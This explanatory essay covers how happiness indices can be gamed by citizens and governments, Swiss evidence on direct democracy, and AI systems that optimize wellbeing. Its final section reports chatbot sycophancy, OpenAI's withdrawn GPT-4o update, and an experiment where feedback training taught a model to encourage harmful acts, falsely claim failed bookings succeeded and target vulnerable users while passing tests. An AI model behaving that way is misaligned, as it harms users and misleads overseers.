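Frey and Gallus expect both citizens and governments to game a happiness index. A left-wing woman living under a right-wing government might rate her life at 5 when she thinks it is a 7, to make the government look bad. A supporter of the government might overstate their happiness to make it look good. Nobody can check their answers, so the only penalty for lying is perhaps a bad conscience, which Frey and Gallus think hardly bothers most people.

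As a calculation, this makes little sense. In a survey of 10,000 people, the woman's lie lowers the average by:

2 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0002 points

That would almost never change a figure published to two decimal places. People may also mind lying more than Frey and Gallus assume, since participants in the coin-flipping experiment exaggerated only slightly even though they could safely have claimed ten heads out of ten.

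She might still understate her happiness to express her anger, much as people vote even though one vote rarely decides an election. There is some evidence that politics affects people's answers in this way. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that Americans rated their own lives lower after a question about the country's direction, but only if they disapproved of that direction. African Americans rated their lives higher after a question about Barack Obama's performance as president.

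These people had no official target to sabotage, so they were probably not answering strategically. Thinking about politics was enough to change their answers. If raising the index were the government's main goal, people might think about the government whenever an interviewer asked how satisfied they were. A gap between supporters' and opponents' answers wouldn't prove that anyone was lying. Some of it might be genuine, since people tend to be happier when their own party is in power.

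Exaggeration on the two sides would partly cancel out. Suppose 45% of people oppose the government and answer 0.3 points too low, while 35% support it and answer 0.3 points too high:

(0.35 − 0.45) × 0.3 = −0.03 points

That looks small, but the UK's average life satisfaction rose by only 0.05 points between 2024 and 2025. The index would also fall whenever the government lost supporters, even if nobody's life had changed.

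People have a stronger reason to misreport their happiness when their answers bring them money. Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The use of happiness research for public policy*, point out that if unhappy regions received larger grants, residents could attract money by understating their happiness. One resident would have little effect on the region's average, but a mayor could organize a campaign. If a fifth of residents answered three points lower, they would lower it by 0.6. Campbell expected local political organizations to run such campaigns, as they campaign for votes.

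A single answer can matter even more in court. Frey and Stutzer imagine judges who award less compensation to accident victims who adapt quickly. Each victim would then have a reason to claim he was still miserable. Strategic answering is therefore a serious threat to any scheme that pays particular people or places for being unhappy, though only a minor one to a national average.

### How a government could raise the figure

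Governments have more to gain than any one citizen and more ways to influence the result. The table draws on both papers and on Frey and Gallus's *Political economy of happiness* (2013).

| Stage | What a government could do |
|---|---|
| Timing | Hold the survey in spring or on Valentine's Day |
| Sampling | Leave out prisoners, immigrants or the mentally ill, and include visitors |
| Questionnaire | Ask about politics after life satisfaction instead of before |
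| Fieldwork | Chase people who are likely to be happy, and ignore others who don't reply |
| Analysis | Discard very low answers as insincere |
| Publication | Switch to a new index that gives a better result |

Frey and Gallus call such methods dubious rather than illegitimate. They reserve the stronger word for outright fraud, such as inventing answers.

Following up some people more persistently than others can greatly change a survey's average happiness score. Suppose life satisfaction averages 8 among 80% of the population and 5 among the rest.

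True average: (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 5) = 7.4

If 60% of the first group answer the survey but only 30% of the second, the index becomes:

(0.48 × 8 + 0.06 × 5) ÷ (0.48 + 0.06) = 7.67

The index is 0.27 points too high and nobody is happier. For comparison, average life satisfaction in the UK rose by 0.29 points from 2012 to 2019.

However, the trick works only once, because if the same shares of people respond next year, the index will still be 7.67. A government that wanted to show further progress would have to miss even more of the unhappy. Statisticians can also correct the figure if they know who is missing. If the second group all live in high-unemployment areas, counting each of their answers twice brings the average back to 7.4. But if they differ from their neighbours only in being unhappy, statisticians can't identify them from official records.

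Leaving people out of the survey population usually matters less. If a government excluded a group that made up 1% of the population and had an average score of 4, the index would rise only from 7.4 to 7.43.

Frey and Gallus may also overstate what a government would gain. They assume that voters would judge it mainly by the index, but they accept that propaganda often fails because people know how changes in prices and jobs affect them. The evidence linking happiness to votes is also about how people feel, not what the government publishes. A voter who rates her life at 3 is unlikely to forgive ministers because the national average has reached 7.67. But she might still believe that other people are doing well and blame herself rather than the government.

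### The effect of question order

The best evidence that a survey's design can move a happiness index comes from an experiment by Gallup, the American polling company. In 2008 its daily survey asked people about politics before asking them to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The ratings shifted when the political questions changed, so in January 2009 Gallup began leaving those questions out for a random half of respondents. For the next three months, people who were asked about politics rated their lives about 0.6 points lower than the others.

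A government whose happiness survey began with political questions could raise the average rating by 0.6 points by moving those questions to the end. That is roughly as large as the apparent fall in Americans' ratings during 2008, the year of the financial crisis. Unemployment alone would have lowered the average by as much only if about three quarters of the population had lost their jobs.

The damage varies between groups. Deaton and Stone found that the order of the questions changed which groups appeared happiest, and that political questions made older people look better off relative to the young. If a government used the survey to decide whom to help, reordering the questions could therefore change which group it helped.

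Gallup later put a question about people's personal lives between the two topics. According to the *World Happiness Report 2013* (2013), this removed over 80% of the effect, though the added question may also influence answers. Gallup also revised its 2008 scores slightly upwards.

Question order can raise scores as well as lower them. In the experiment described in *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction*, students rated their lives higher overall if they had first rated particular parts of them. Their answers were also more reliable, so a government could honestly defend the change as an improvement and still get a higher index. But Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found no effect of order among 874 people in Germany, though their questions were about political solidarity rather than happiness.

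These experiments show how easily a government could move an index, but they don't show that any government has done so. Outsiders can spot changes to a published questionnaire fairly easily, but selective follow-up is harder for them to detect.

### Happiness targets in China

There is little direct evidence of governments distorting happiness indices, because few have tied officials' careers to one. China came closer than most, and when it announced plans for a happiness index, a consultant interviewed in *China to measure happiness* (Ford, 2006) guaranteed that the country would "officially be one happy country", because complaining could be dangerous.

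In 2011, Chinese Premier Wen Jiabao said that the main test of officials' work should be "whether the people feel happy and satisfied, rather than skyscrapers" (Xinhua, 2011). The southern province of Guangdong drafted an index with 84 indicators, 49 based on statistics and the rest on people's own views. It planned to use the index to assess officials (South China Morning Post, *'Happy index' will grade work of officials*). By late 2012, 18 provinces and more than 100 cities had adopted happiness indices or similar programmes. One city reported that 95.9% of its residents were content (South China Morning Post, *China authorities pushing happiness amid rising discontent*).

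A figure of 95.9% is suspicious but doesn't prove manipulation, since a survey that counts "fairly happy" people as happy can produce very high percentages. Governments can also change what "happiness" means. An opinion article in China Daily (2012) explained that the happiness governments emphasized was people's satisfaction with the government's performance, not their personal feelings. Under that definition, a city could raise its "happiness" by improving its image, even if its residents became lonelier or more anxious.

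There is clearer evidence of cheating in Chinese surveys of living standards and public services:

- Officials in Gaochun, a county near Nanjing, gave residents a sheet of answers to a provincial survey about life in 2008. China Digital Times' *How Local Officials in Jiangsu Manipulate "Well-off Society" Survey Results* translates it. Residents were to say that their living standards had improved and that they were satisfied with their housing, roads and air. A note told them to answer any other questions truthfully.
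- In Ankang, in north-west China, parents received a letter with suggested answers to a telephone poll, including that their neighbourhood was "safe". A local official told Beijing Youth Daily (2016) that the answers were only for reference.
- Jiang and Zhou describe a notice offering 100 to 300 yuan to people who could provide a recording of themselves answering "satisfied" or "safe". Six officials were later disciplined.

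Local officials may also influence who takes part. In 2020 the central government surveyed the public about how well provinces were running education. The Hunan Education Supervision Committee Office told each county to organize at least 100 residents, teachers and pupils to respond (*关于开展2020年对省级人民政府履行教育职责情况满意度调查的通知*, 2020). It also asked for truthful results, and there is no sign that it wanted only satisfied people. But an official who is free to choose the respondents could leave out dissatisfied people without being told to.

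In these cases, unlike the ones Frey and Gallus had in mind, officials coached, pressed or paid citizens to answer dishonestly. Nobody knows how common this is, because the only evidence is the cases that came to light. The surveys also didn't measure happiness, but residents who will say on request that their water is clean would probably say that they are happy too.

### What happened to other official targets

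Governments, including democratic ones, have manipulated many other statistics. In the 1980s, as unemployment became a major political issue, Britain based its headline jobless figure on the number of people claiming benefits. The government then repeatedly changed the rules for claiming. Frey and Stutzer quote a study that found all but one of the changes lowered the count.

According to Frey and Gallus, Argentina's official inflation rate was 9.7% when the true rate was reported to be close to 24%. Shoppers can check such a figure by comparing prices with last year's, and economists can collect prices themselves. A false happiness index would be harder to expose in one respect, because nobody can observe the true answers. But Frey and Stutzer point out that surveys are cheap enough for independent researchers to repeat.

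The economist Luis Martínez checked countries' reported economic growth against satellite images of their lights at night. For the same increase in lights, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimated in a 2022 paper that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so they would report a true rate of 2% as 2.7%. His results suggest that a free press and political opposition limit such cheating, so a happiness index should be harder to manipulate in Denmark than in China. The results don't show that democracies report honestly, because he used democracies as the standard of comparison.

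Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's 2006 study of the English health service probably offers the closest parallel to an official who depends on a target but can't simply invent the figures. Hospital managers risked losing their jobs if emergency patients waited longer than four hours. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them in time, and those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. As Campbell predicted, the target distorted the treatment as well as the figures. But Bevan and Hood also reported large improvements in measured waiting times, and cheating is unlikely to explain all of them.

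A target can therefore produce real and false progress at the same time. The recovery rate in England's therapy programme seems to have remained reasonably informative after years as a target. A happiness index is probably more vulnerable to distortion than either of these measures, because ministers can do so little to raise it honestly. Hiring more nurses can shorten a hospital's queues, but no department can be sure of raising national life satisfaction by 0.1 points before an election.

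### Which safeguards would work?

Frey and Stutzer suggest collecting happiness data through a statistics office that is independent of the government, as many central banks are. If the office published its questionnaire, response rates and methods in advance, ministers would find it hard to change the order of the questions or leave out unhappy groups. The office couldn't stop citizens from expressing their political views in their answers, or local officials from coaching them.

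Legal independence isn't enough unless somebody enforces it. The National Bureau of Statistics' *基本公共服务满意度调查制度* (2025), China's rules for surveys about public services, cites laws that forbid officials to alter data or hint that respondents should give false answers. Yet Caixin's *China Orders Six Provinces to Get Data Fabrication Under Control* (2023) reported that the bureau inspected six provinces that year and found problems that included falsified data. Frey and Stutzer themselves say their proposals remain untested.

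**Several indicators.** Frey and Gallus recommend publishing many measures, because a government would find it difficult to manipulate all of them. If life satisfaction rose while anxiety and suicide also rose, journalists would have good reason to ask questions. But a long list also gives ministers more to choose from. Suppose they can pick from five unrelated measures, each equally likely to rise or fall by chance. The probability that at least one rises is:

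1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%

The statistics office should therefore decide in advance which measures it will publish, and publish all of them every time. It should include averages as well as the number of people below a threshold, because threshold figures are easier to game.

Officials can't easily prepare people for a survey that hasn't been announced. A separate team could pick 1,000 people at random and keep contacting them until nearly all had answered. The average of their answers would have a margin of error of about 0.12 points, small enough to reveal the 0.27-point error in the earlier example. The team could also randomize the order of the questions, as Gallup did, to see how much politics was affecting the answers.

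Secrecy is a problem in a democracy, because citizens should be able to see how the state measures its performance. The office could reduce this problem by publishing the methods and results afterwards. It would also have to keep the main survey unchanged so that results from different years remain comparable.

The safest approach is to use happiness data to evaluate programmes, without rewarding officials for a high total. A government could find out whether therapy, job training or a new park helps people without promising to raise the national average or linking anyone's pay to it. Campbell wanted researchers to evaluate policies rather than the people who run them, partly because administrators can sabotage an evaluation that threatens their careers. Frey and Stutzer see no reason for people to answer strategically as long as the survey isn't tied to a particular policy goal.

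This weakens the manipulation argument against Layard and his colleagues. Their method for dividing a budget depends on how much each programme changes people's happiness, which a government can estimate without being judged by a national index. But if money goes to the programmes that produce the most WELLBYs per pound, departments gain by exaggerating their own results. Suppose a training scheme raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points. If its staff persuade participants to answer 0.1 points higher, the scheme will appear to produce 50% more WELLBYs than it does, and it may take funding from a better one.

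Researchers who don't work for the scheme should therefore collect the answers, preferably without telling participants which programme is under evaluation. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the test.

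## Can happiness research improve institutions without a happiness target?

Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer do happiness research and want the public to benefit from it, but they oppose setting a national happiness target for officials to maximize. They propose using the research to inform public debate and to choose better rules, such as who decides on taxes or when citizens can force a referendum. Their best-known evidence, from Switzerland, has not held up well, but the proposal doesn't depend on that one result.

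### Choosing the rules before knowing who gains

The approach comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock distinguished between choosing the rules of politics and acting within them. A shopkeeper voting on a bypass knows that she will lose trade if it is built. But when her town chooses a rule for approving roads over the next fifty years, she can't know whether she will be a shopkeeper, a commuter or someone living beside a new road. She therefore has a reason to want a rule that treats all three fairly.

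Frey and Stutzer call this a "veil of uncertainty". Buchanan and Tullock's voters know who they are, unlike people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, but they don't know how a rule will affect them later. If everyone would agree to a rule under these conditions, its justification doesn't depend on any outside standard of a good life.

The earlier example, in which judges award less to accident victims who adapt quickly, shows how this could work. After an accident, quick adapters will oppose that policy and slow adapters will support it. Before an accident, nobody knows which group they will belong to, or whether they will be hurt at all, so they could agree on one principle for everyone. They can use happiness research to learn how much people usually adapt, but they have to decide whether adaptation should affect compensation.

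Buchanan and Tullock's school of economics, public choice, assumes that politicians pursue their own interests as other people do. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, write a governing politician's goal as:

G = G(H, P, I)

A minister who is sure of re-election pursues a mixture of the population's happiness, the private benefits of power and the party's ideology, while one who might lose pursues votes, which depend only partly on happiness. Neither has much reason to follow an economist's formula for maximizing happiness, so Frey and Stutzer would rather improve the rules that make politicians respond to voters. Their argument holds even if most ministers mean well, because rules that restrain the selfish ones are still a sensible precaution.

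In practice, the veil hides less about people's futures than it does in theory. A rich man of fifty can be fairly sure that he will still be rich at sixty, so he knows how a tax rule is likely to affect him. Ministers who benefit from the existing rules also have an incentive to keep them. Delaying a new rule for twenty years would make its effects on particular people harder to predict, but a delay wouldn't work for an urgent problem.

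### The value of having a say

Procedural utility is the wellbeing that people get from how decisions are made, apart from the outcome. A tenant might be pleased that her landlord asked her before repainting the stairs, even if he chose a colour she disliked. In *Happiness and Public Choice*, Frey and Stutzer (2010) argue that fair procedures meet people's needs for autonomy, competence and connection. They think a happiness target would sacrifice some of this wellbeing by reducing citizens to "metric stations" that supply readings but make no decisions.

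A field experiment in Indonesia gives good evidence that procedures matter. Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 villages to choose development projects either through representatives or by a direct vote of all villagers. The two methods led to much the same projects, but *Happiness and Public Policy* (Stutzer 2019) reports that villagers who voted directly were much more satisfied with the choice, expected to benefit more and were more likely to think it fair. The experiment doesn't show that voting made them more satisfied with their lives, which is what a happiness survey would measure.

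### Direct democracy in Switzerland

Switzerland's 26 cantons, similar to American states, differ in how easily citizens can force a vote. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (1999) compared the cantons using a 1992 survey in which 6,134 residents rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. The average was 8.2, and 29% answered 10, "completely satisfied".

The researchers scored each canton's direct democracy from 1 to 6, based on citizens' powers to propose constitutional changes and laws, and to block laws and new spending. A canton scored higher if citizens needed fewer signatures, had longer to collect them or could challenge smaller amounts of spending. Geneva scored lowest, at 1.75, and Basel-Landschaft highest, at 5.69.

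The table gives the estimated effects on the share of people who were completely satisfied, after adjusting for age, education, family, income, employment and type of community.

| Difference | Change in the share completely satisfied |
|---|---|
| One more point on the democracy index | +2.8 percentage points |
| Living in Basel-Landschaft instead of Geneva | +11 |
| Monthly income of 2,000–3,000 francs instead of less | +2.9 |
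| Being unemployed instead of employed | −21.1 |

A one-point increase in the index has about the same effect on happiness as moving out of the lowest income group. Unemployment has a far larger effect, but it affects only a minority of people, while a canton's constitution applies to everyone who lives there.

Happy people might also have created more democratic institutions. Frey and Stutzer think this is unlikely, because citizens began winning these rights in the nineteenth century and the cantons' rankings changed fairly little between 1970 and 1996.

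Researchers compared citizens with foreigners to separate procedural utility from the benefits of better policies. Both use the same roads and schools, but foreigners generally can't vote in referendums.

| | Number of people | Effect of one more index point |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 5,391 | +3.4 percentage points |
| Foreigners | 743 | +1.0 |

If foreigners get only the benefits of better policies, the rest of the citizens' gain comes from being able to take part:

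(3.4 − 1.0) ÷ 3.4 = 71%

Frey and Stutzer describe this as two thirds. But the estimate for foreigners is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and by the study's own thresholds the gap between citizens and foreigners isn't significant even at the 10% level. Foreigners may also benefit less from the policies themselves. If citizens vote for generous pensions that require decades of residence, a recent arrival gains little, and the difference appears in the comparison as procedural utility.

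### Is it democracy or language?

The more serious problem is that direct democracy in Switzerland correlates with language. The five cantons with the lowest direct democracy scores are all mainly French- or Italian-speaking, and every canton scoring above 4 is mainly German-speaking. Comparing cantons therefore partly means comparing cultures, which may differ in how satisfied people are or in how they answer surveys.

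When Frey and Stutzer added each canton's majority language to their model, the effect of direct democracy hardly changed. But *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) used newer data from the Swiss Household Panel and controlled more carefully for language and religion. It found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction after accounting for language, and no effect within language groups, where culture should differ less.

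Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2012), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, also found very little evidence of a robust link between direct democracy and happiness. Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen told swissinfo.ch that the effect disappears once the analysis includes satisfaction with democracy. That alone wouldn't refute Frey and Stutzer, because direct democracy might make people happier by making them more satisfied with how they are governed. The lack of an effect within language groups is stronger evidence against their claim.

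Larger differences in democracy may still matter. All Swiss citizens have the same rights in national referendums, so even the least democratic canton is very democratic by world standards. In *Is It Culture or Democracy?*, Dorn, Fischer and colleagues (2006) studied nearly 26,000 people in 28 countries, including Russia and Britain. People in more democratic countries were happier, even after adjusting for income, language and religion. A one-point increase on a seven-point democracy scale was associated with about the same rise in a poor person's chance of being very happy as an extra $7,000 a year.

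This result is only suggestive, because countries differ in many other ways and the effects of those differences are hard to separate with only 28 countries. It also doesn't show whether a country that already holds free elections should add referendums. The Swiss evidence was supposed to answer that question but is too weak to do so.

### Smoking bans, working hours and aircraft noise

Researchers can study many other rules in the same way. According to Stutzer, an American study found that likely smokers were happier where cigarette taxes were higher, but he and Reto Odermatt found the opposite in the European Union. They also found that smokers who wanted to quit were more satisfied with their lives under comprehensive smoking bans. One explanation is that seeing other people smoke triggers cravings. Voters could use such findings to decide whether they want a ban, a tax or neither, although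 the conflicting results on taxes are a reason for caution.

A legal limit on working hours could help people like the two neighbours described earlier, who work longer to out-earn each other. Frey and Stutzer suggest that people might vote for maximum hours or compulsory holidays if they learned that they overestimate the satisfaction they will get from possessions and underestimate what they will get from time with friends. They would be limiting themselves, but the law would also bind the minority who really do prefer to work.

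Life satisfaction data can also help value public goods and nuisances, which have no market price. Economists usually infer the cost of aircraft noise from house prices or ask people what they would pay for quiet. House prices are unreliable where governments control rents, and people asked about noise may exaggerate or give a figure they haven't thought about. Researchers can instead use wellbeing valuation, which compares the life satisfaction of people exposed to different amounts of noise and calculates how much extra income would make up for the difference. Respondents don't have to know the study is about noise.

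Suppose noise lowers life satisfaction by 0.05 points for someone with an income of £30,000, and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income:

0.05 = b × ln(new income ÷ £30,000)

The earlier estimate that doubling a British household's income adds 0.14 points implies that b is about 0.20, so the extra income needed is about £8,500 a year. The Swedish lottery study implies that b is about 0.42, which reduces that amount to £3,800. The harm from the noise is the same in both calculations, but its price more than halves because the second estimate of income's effect is larger.

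Cheaper housing can also make a survey understate the harm from noise. If low rents under the flight path fully made up for the noise, residents would be as satisfied as anyone else, and the survey would show no harm. Researchers therefore need to add the rent discount to any remaining loss of satisfaction.

### Is this still happiness maximization?

Choosing a rule because it makes people happier uses happiness as the standard, even if nobody calls it a target. Frey and Stutzer would answer that citizens decide how much happiness matters. A single mother might care more about her responsibilities than her own feelings, and a religious voter might put faith first. Both can read the research and still vote for a rule that makes people slightly less happy.

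This differs from Layard's proposal, but whether it leads to different choices depends on what citizens want. For example, three people might have to choose between two rules. Under the first, they would rate their lives at 8, 8 and 5, and under the second at 7, 7 and 6. If each is equally likely to end up in any position and cares only about their expected happiness, they will all choose the first rule because its average is higher, and so would a happiness maximizer. They would choose differently only if they were cautious or cared about something else, such as freedom.

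The lack of evidence about causes is harder to answer. Stutzer replied to Frijters and colleagues that most happiness research shows only correlations. He pointed out that two studies of the same British reform, which kept pupils in school for an extra year, reached opposite conclusions about its effect on life satisfaction. He also warned that policies can have side effects. For example, stronger job protection reassures people who have jobs, but it may discourage employers from hiring people who don't.

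These are good reasons to distrust a precise ranking of policies, but they apply at least as strongly to research on institutions. A government can often test therapy in a randomized trial, but it can hardly assign constitutions at random, and there are only 26 Swiss cantons to compare. Stutzer argues that mistakes do less harm when evidence must withstand public debate before anyone acts on it. The debate over the Swiss study supports him to some extent, since other researchers challenged the result. But that debate took years, and a country that had rewritten its constitution in the meantime could not easily have reversed the change.

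### Somebody still has to divide the budget

Layard complained in *Happiness* that there are "many major choices where rules provide little guidance" (quoted by Frey and Stutzer), such as how to treat criminals and solve traffic problems. A good constitution can determine who sets the health budget, but not whether the next million pounds should go to therapy or hip replacements.

Frey and Stutzer have a partial answer, because they want happiness research to inform everyday politics as well as the choice of rules. Stutzer accepts that officials can compare projects by the wellbeing they produce per pound, but he rejects making the comparison binding. In the earlier example of a regional authority, officials could publish figures showing that counselling produces 500 WELLBYs per £1 million and a bypass 100. Councillors could still build the bypass, but they would have to explain to voters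 why they chose it.

The Treasury's manual already allows something close to this. It is reasonable when the estimates are uncertain and the public cares about more than happiness. But it also lets councillors ignore good evidence, and people with depression may lose out to better-organized motorists. Advocates of a happiness target have a fair complaint, since Frey and Stutzer expect self-interested politicians to misuse this freedom.

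### Designing the measure together

Some critics, including Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues, would have citizens help decide what to measure. People in debt might say that an advice service should be judged by whether clients can sleep and can open their post without dread. A life satisfaction question could miss both improvements, especially in a small survey.

In the constitutional approach, Frey and Stutzer want people to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of different measures, then choose one under agreed decision rules. They also mention George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel's proposal that citizens deliberate after learning what researchers know about how experiences feel. Such deliberation could help with the problem of adaptation, since people who have never lost a leg could hear from those who have before deciding how much priority to give preventing amputations.

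Designing measures with the people who use a service makes it harder to divide limited money between services. If debtors choose to measure sleep and dread, and park users choose safety and quiet, a council can't compare the two services directly. It could ask both groups the life satisfaction question and let each add its own measures. The council could then compare the services roughly without treating life satisfaction as the whole result. It would also have to recruit and pay participants to avoid the unbalanced turnout of public meetings.

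## What do these arguments imply for AI systems that optimize a measure of human flourishing?

Some advocates of happiness policy are now interested in software that pursues the same goal. Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, which Layard's co-author De Neve directs, lists "optimising wellbeing in algorithms" among its research topics in its *Annual Report 26*. Companies that run social media feeds and chatbots already adjust their systems to raise a chosen number, as a happiness-maximizing government would. The number is usually clicks, time spent or ratings of single answers, though some companies have tried measures closer to wellbeing.

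### From watch time to wellbeing

Recommender systems choose which posts or videos a person sees. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) describes how YouTube changed its system. YouTube first tried to increase the time people spent watching, on the theory that people who watch longer are happier. Around 2015, it also began asking viewers whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations, and used the answers to adjust the system.

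Facebook went further in 2018, citing research on wellbeing. It asked a panel of thousands of users which interactions they had found meaningful, trained a model to predict which posts would lead to such interactions, and ranked those posts higher in the feed. But meaningful interactions are only one possible cause of wellbeing. Stray found no record that either company had consulted users about its change or published the effects on them. According to *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing*, the documents known as the Facebook Files, which emerged three years later, showed that many features of social media still harmed users' wellbeing.

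For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 election. In the alternative feeds, a browser extension reordered or replaced posts to favour things like constructive posts and reliable news. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, but wellbeing didn't change, and people reported slightly more negative experiences on the platforms. This suggests that content which seems good for people may not make them any happier, though a feed designed for wellbeing might still do so, since these feeds were mostly designed to reduce polarization.

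Companies can also measure wellbeing without optimizing it. In May 2020, IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for doing this. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020) explain in *IEEE 7010* that an organization asks users and other affected people what effects they expect from a product. It then picks indicators from twelve domains, such as health, work and affect, and collects data before and after. The practice is voluntary, and the organization assesses itself. IEEE (2020) still lists it as active, but the group that wrote it has no current projects.

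*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) presents a benchmark that scores chatbots on seven dimensions, including happiness, relationships, and faith and spirituality. No model it tested reached the threshold of 90 on all seven. A benchmark like this scores the model, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that anybody who used the model became happier.

### How training on approval can go wrong

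Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends on whether people like an answer, the model learns to write answers people like. People often like accuracy or clarity, but they can also like flattery, so the model can learn to flatter them, including by agreeing with them when they are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it can develop without anyone intending it.

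Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to put their savings into a friend's risky business. Most appreciate an honest warning, but 2% want only encouragement. The invented figures show how many would give the answer a thumbs-up.

| What the chatbot does | Most users (98%) | Users who want encouragement (2%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 30% | 90% | 31.2% |
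| Encourages only the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the chatbot's ratings, so training would steer the chatbot away from it. But the chatbot gets the most approval by warning most people and encouraging the few who most need a warning. This raises average approval by 1.4 points, so a company that looked only at the average would think the chatbot had improved.

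### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but this is unproven because OpenAI didn't isolate their effect.

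Before release, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and automated evaluations showed no problem, though none of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

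### Training a chatbot on simulated users

An earlier experiment shows how much worse this can get. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small model that had already gone through safety training and trained it repeatedly on ratings from simulated users, played by other models. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

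- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings afterwards if they did. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
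- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions, and the chatbot learned to agree with even the most extreme ones.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, it appeared even when only 2% of users rewarded it. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background information and treated everyone else properly, as in the invented example. The trained chatbot scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

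Two remedies worked poorly. Adding safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training material, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the chatbot's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying but steered people away from booking more often.

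The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, and nobody knows what share of real users would reward such behaviour. The models are also small and old by late 2026 standards. The experiment shows that training a model on approval can lead it to exploit vulnerable people, but not how often this happens in real products.

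### Is approval really to blame?

Recent research suggests that ratings are only part of the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Once the models had been trained on example conversations, their flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

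Human raters don't seem to have a strong taste for flattery either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. In the collection with the largest gap, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. Much of this preference for agreement was harmless because the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users compare answers, people clearly preferred answers that agreed with mistaken claims about morals or relationships.

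These results don't rule out users' thumbs-up ratings as a cause of flattery. Yang and colleagues studied models trained on fixed sets of paired answers, while a company that keeps retraining a model on its users' ratings gives it repeated chances to learn what pleases them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also cites a study of 17 models in which later training did amplify flattery.

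Bhattacharjee and colleagues also had an automated judge reward a small model for values such as supportiveness and empathy, which they chose because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. After training, the model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with those values played down. The effect is small, but it matters for anyone who wants AI to promote wellbeing because it shows that rewarding kindness can also produce flattery.

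### Do current models still flatter people?

AI models flatter people who press them. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in September 2026. A simulated user talked to each model for ten turns, repeating requests, pushing back or mentioning personal worries. In 390 conversations designed to provoke flattery, the models' failure rates ranged from 26% to 64%. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed them.

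These rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because the researchers tried to write difficult scenarios. They made two versions of each, and if one of the eight models failed only one version, they kept the version it failed. They also tried giving the models different instructions, and used 110 other conversations to test for coldness, meaning that a model ignored or distorted what the person had shared.

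| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: flattery | Gemini 3.8 Flash: coldness | GPT-6 Astra: flattery | GPT-6 Astra: coldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Balance accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

A company that measured only flattery would choose the accuracy instructions and might not notice that its chatbot's replies had become cold. The balanced instructions look best overall, but Pulipaka and colleagues wrote them with their own scoring rules in mind, so these instructions may work less well elsewhere.

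### Measuring one person at a time

A chatbot can avoid some of the problems with adding up people's happiness ratings by asking the same person every week how she is doing. If it compares her answers only with her own earlier ones, it doesn't matter whether her 7 means the same as her neighbour's. The problem returns when a company averages different users' answers to decide which version of the chatbot to release.

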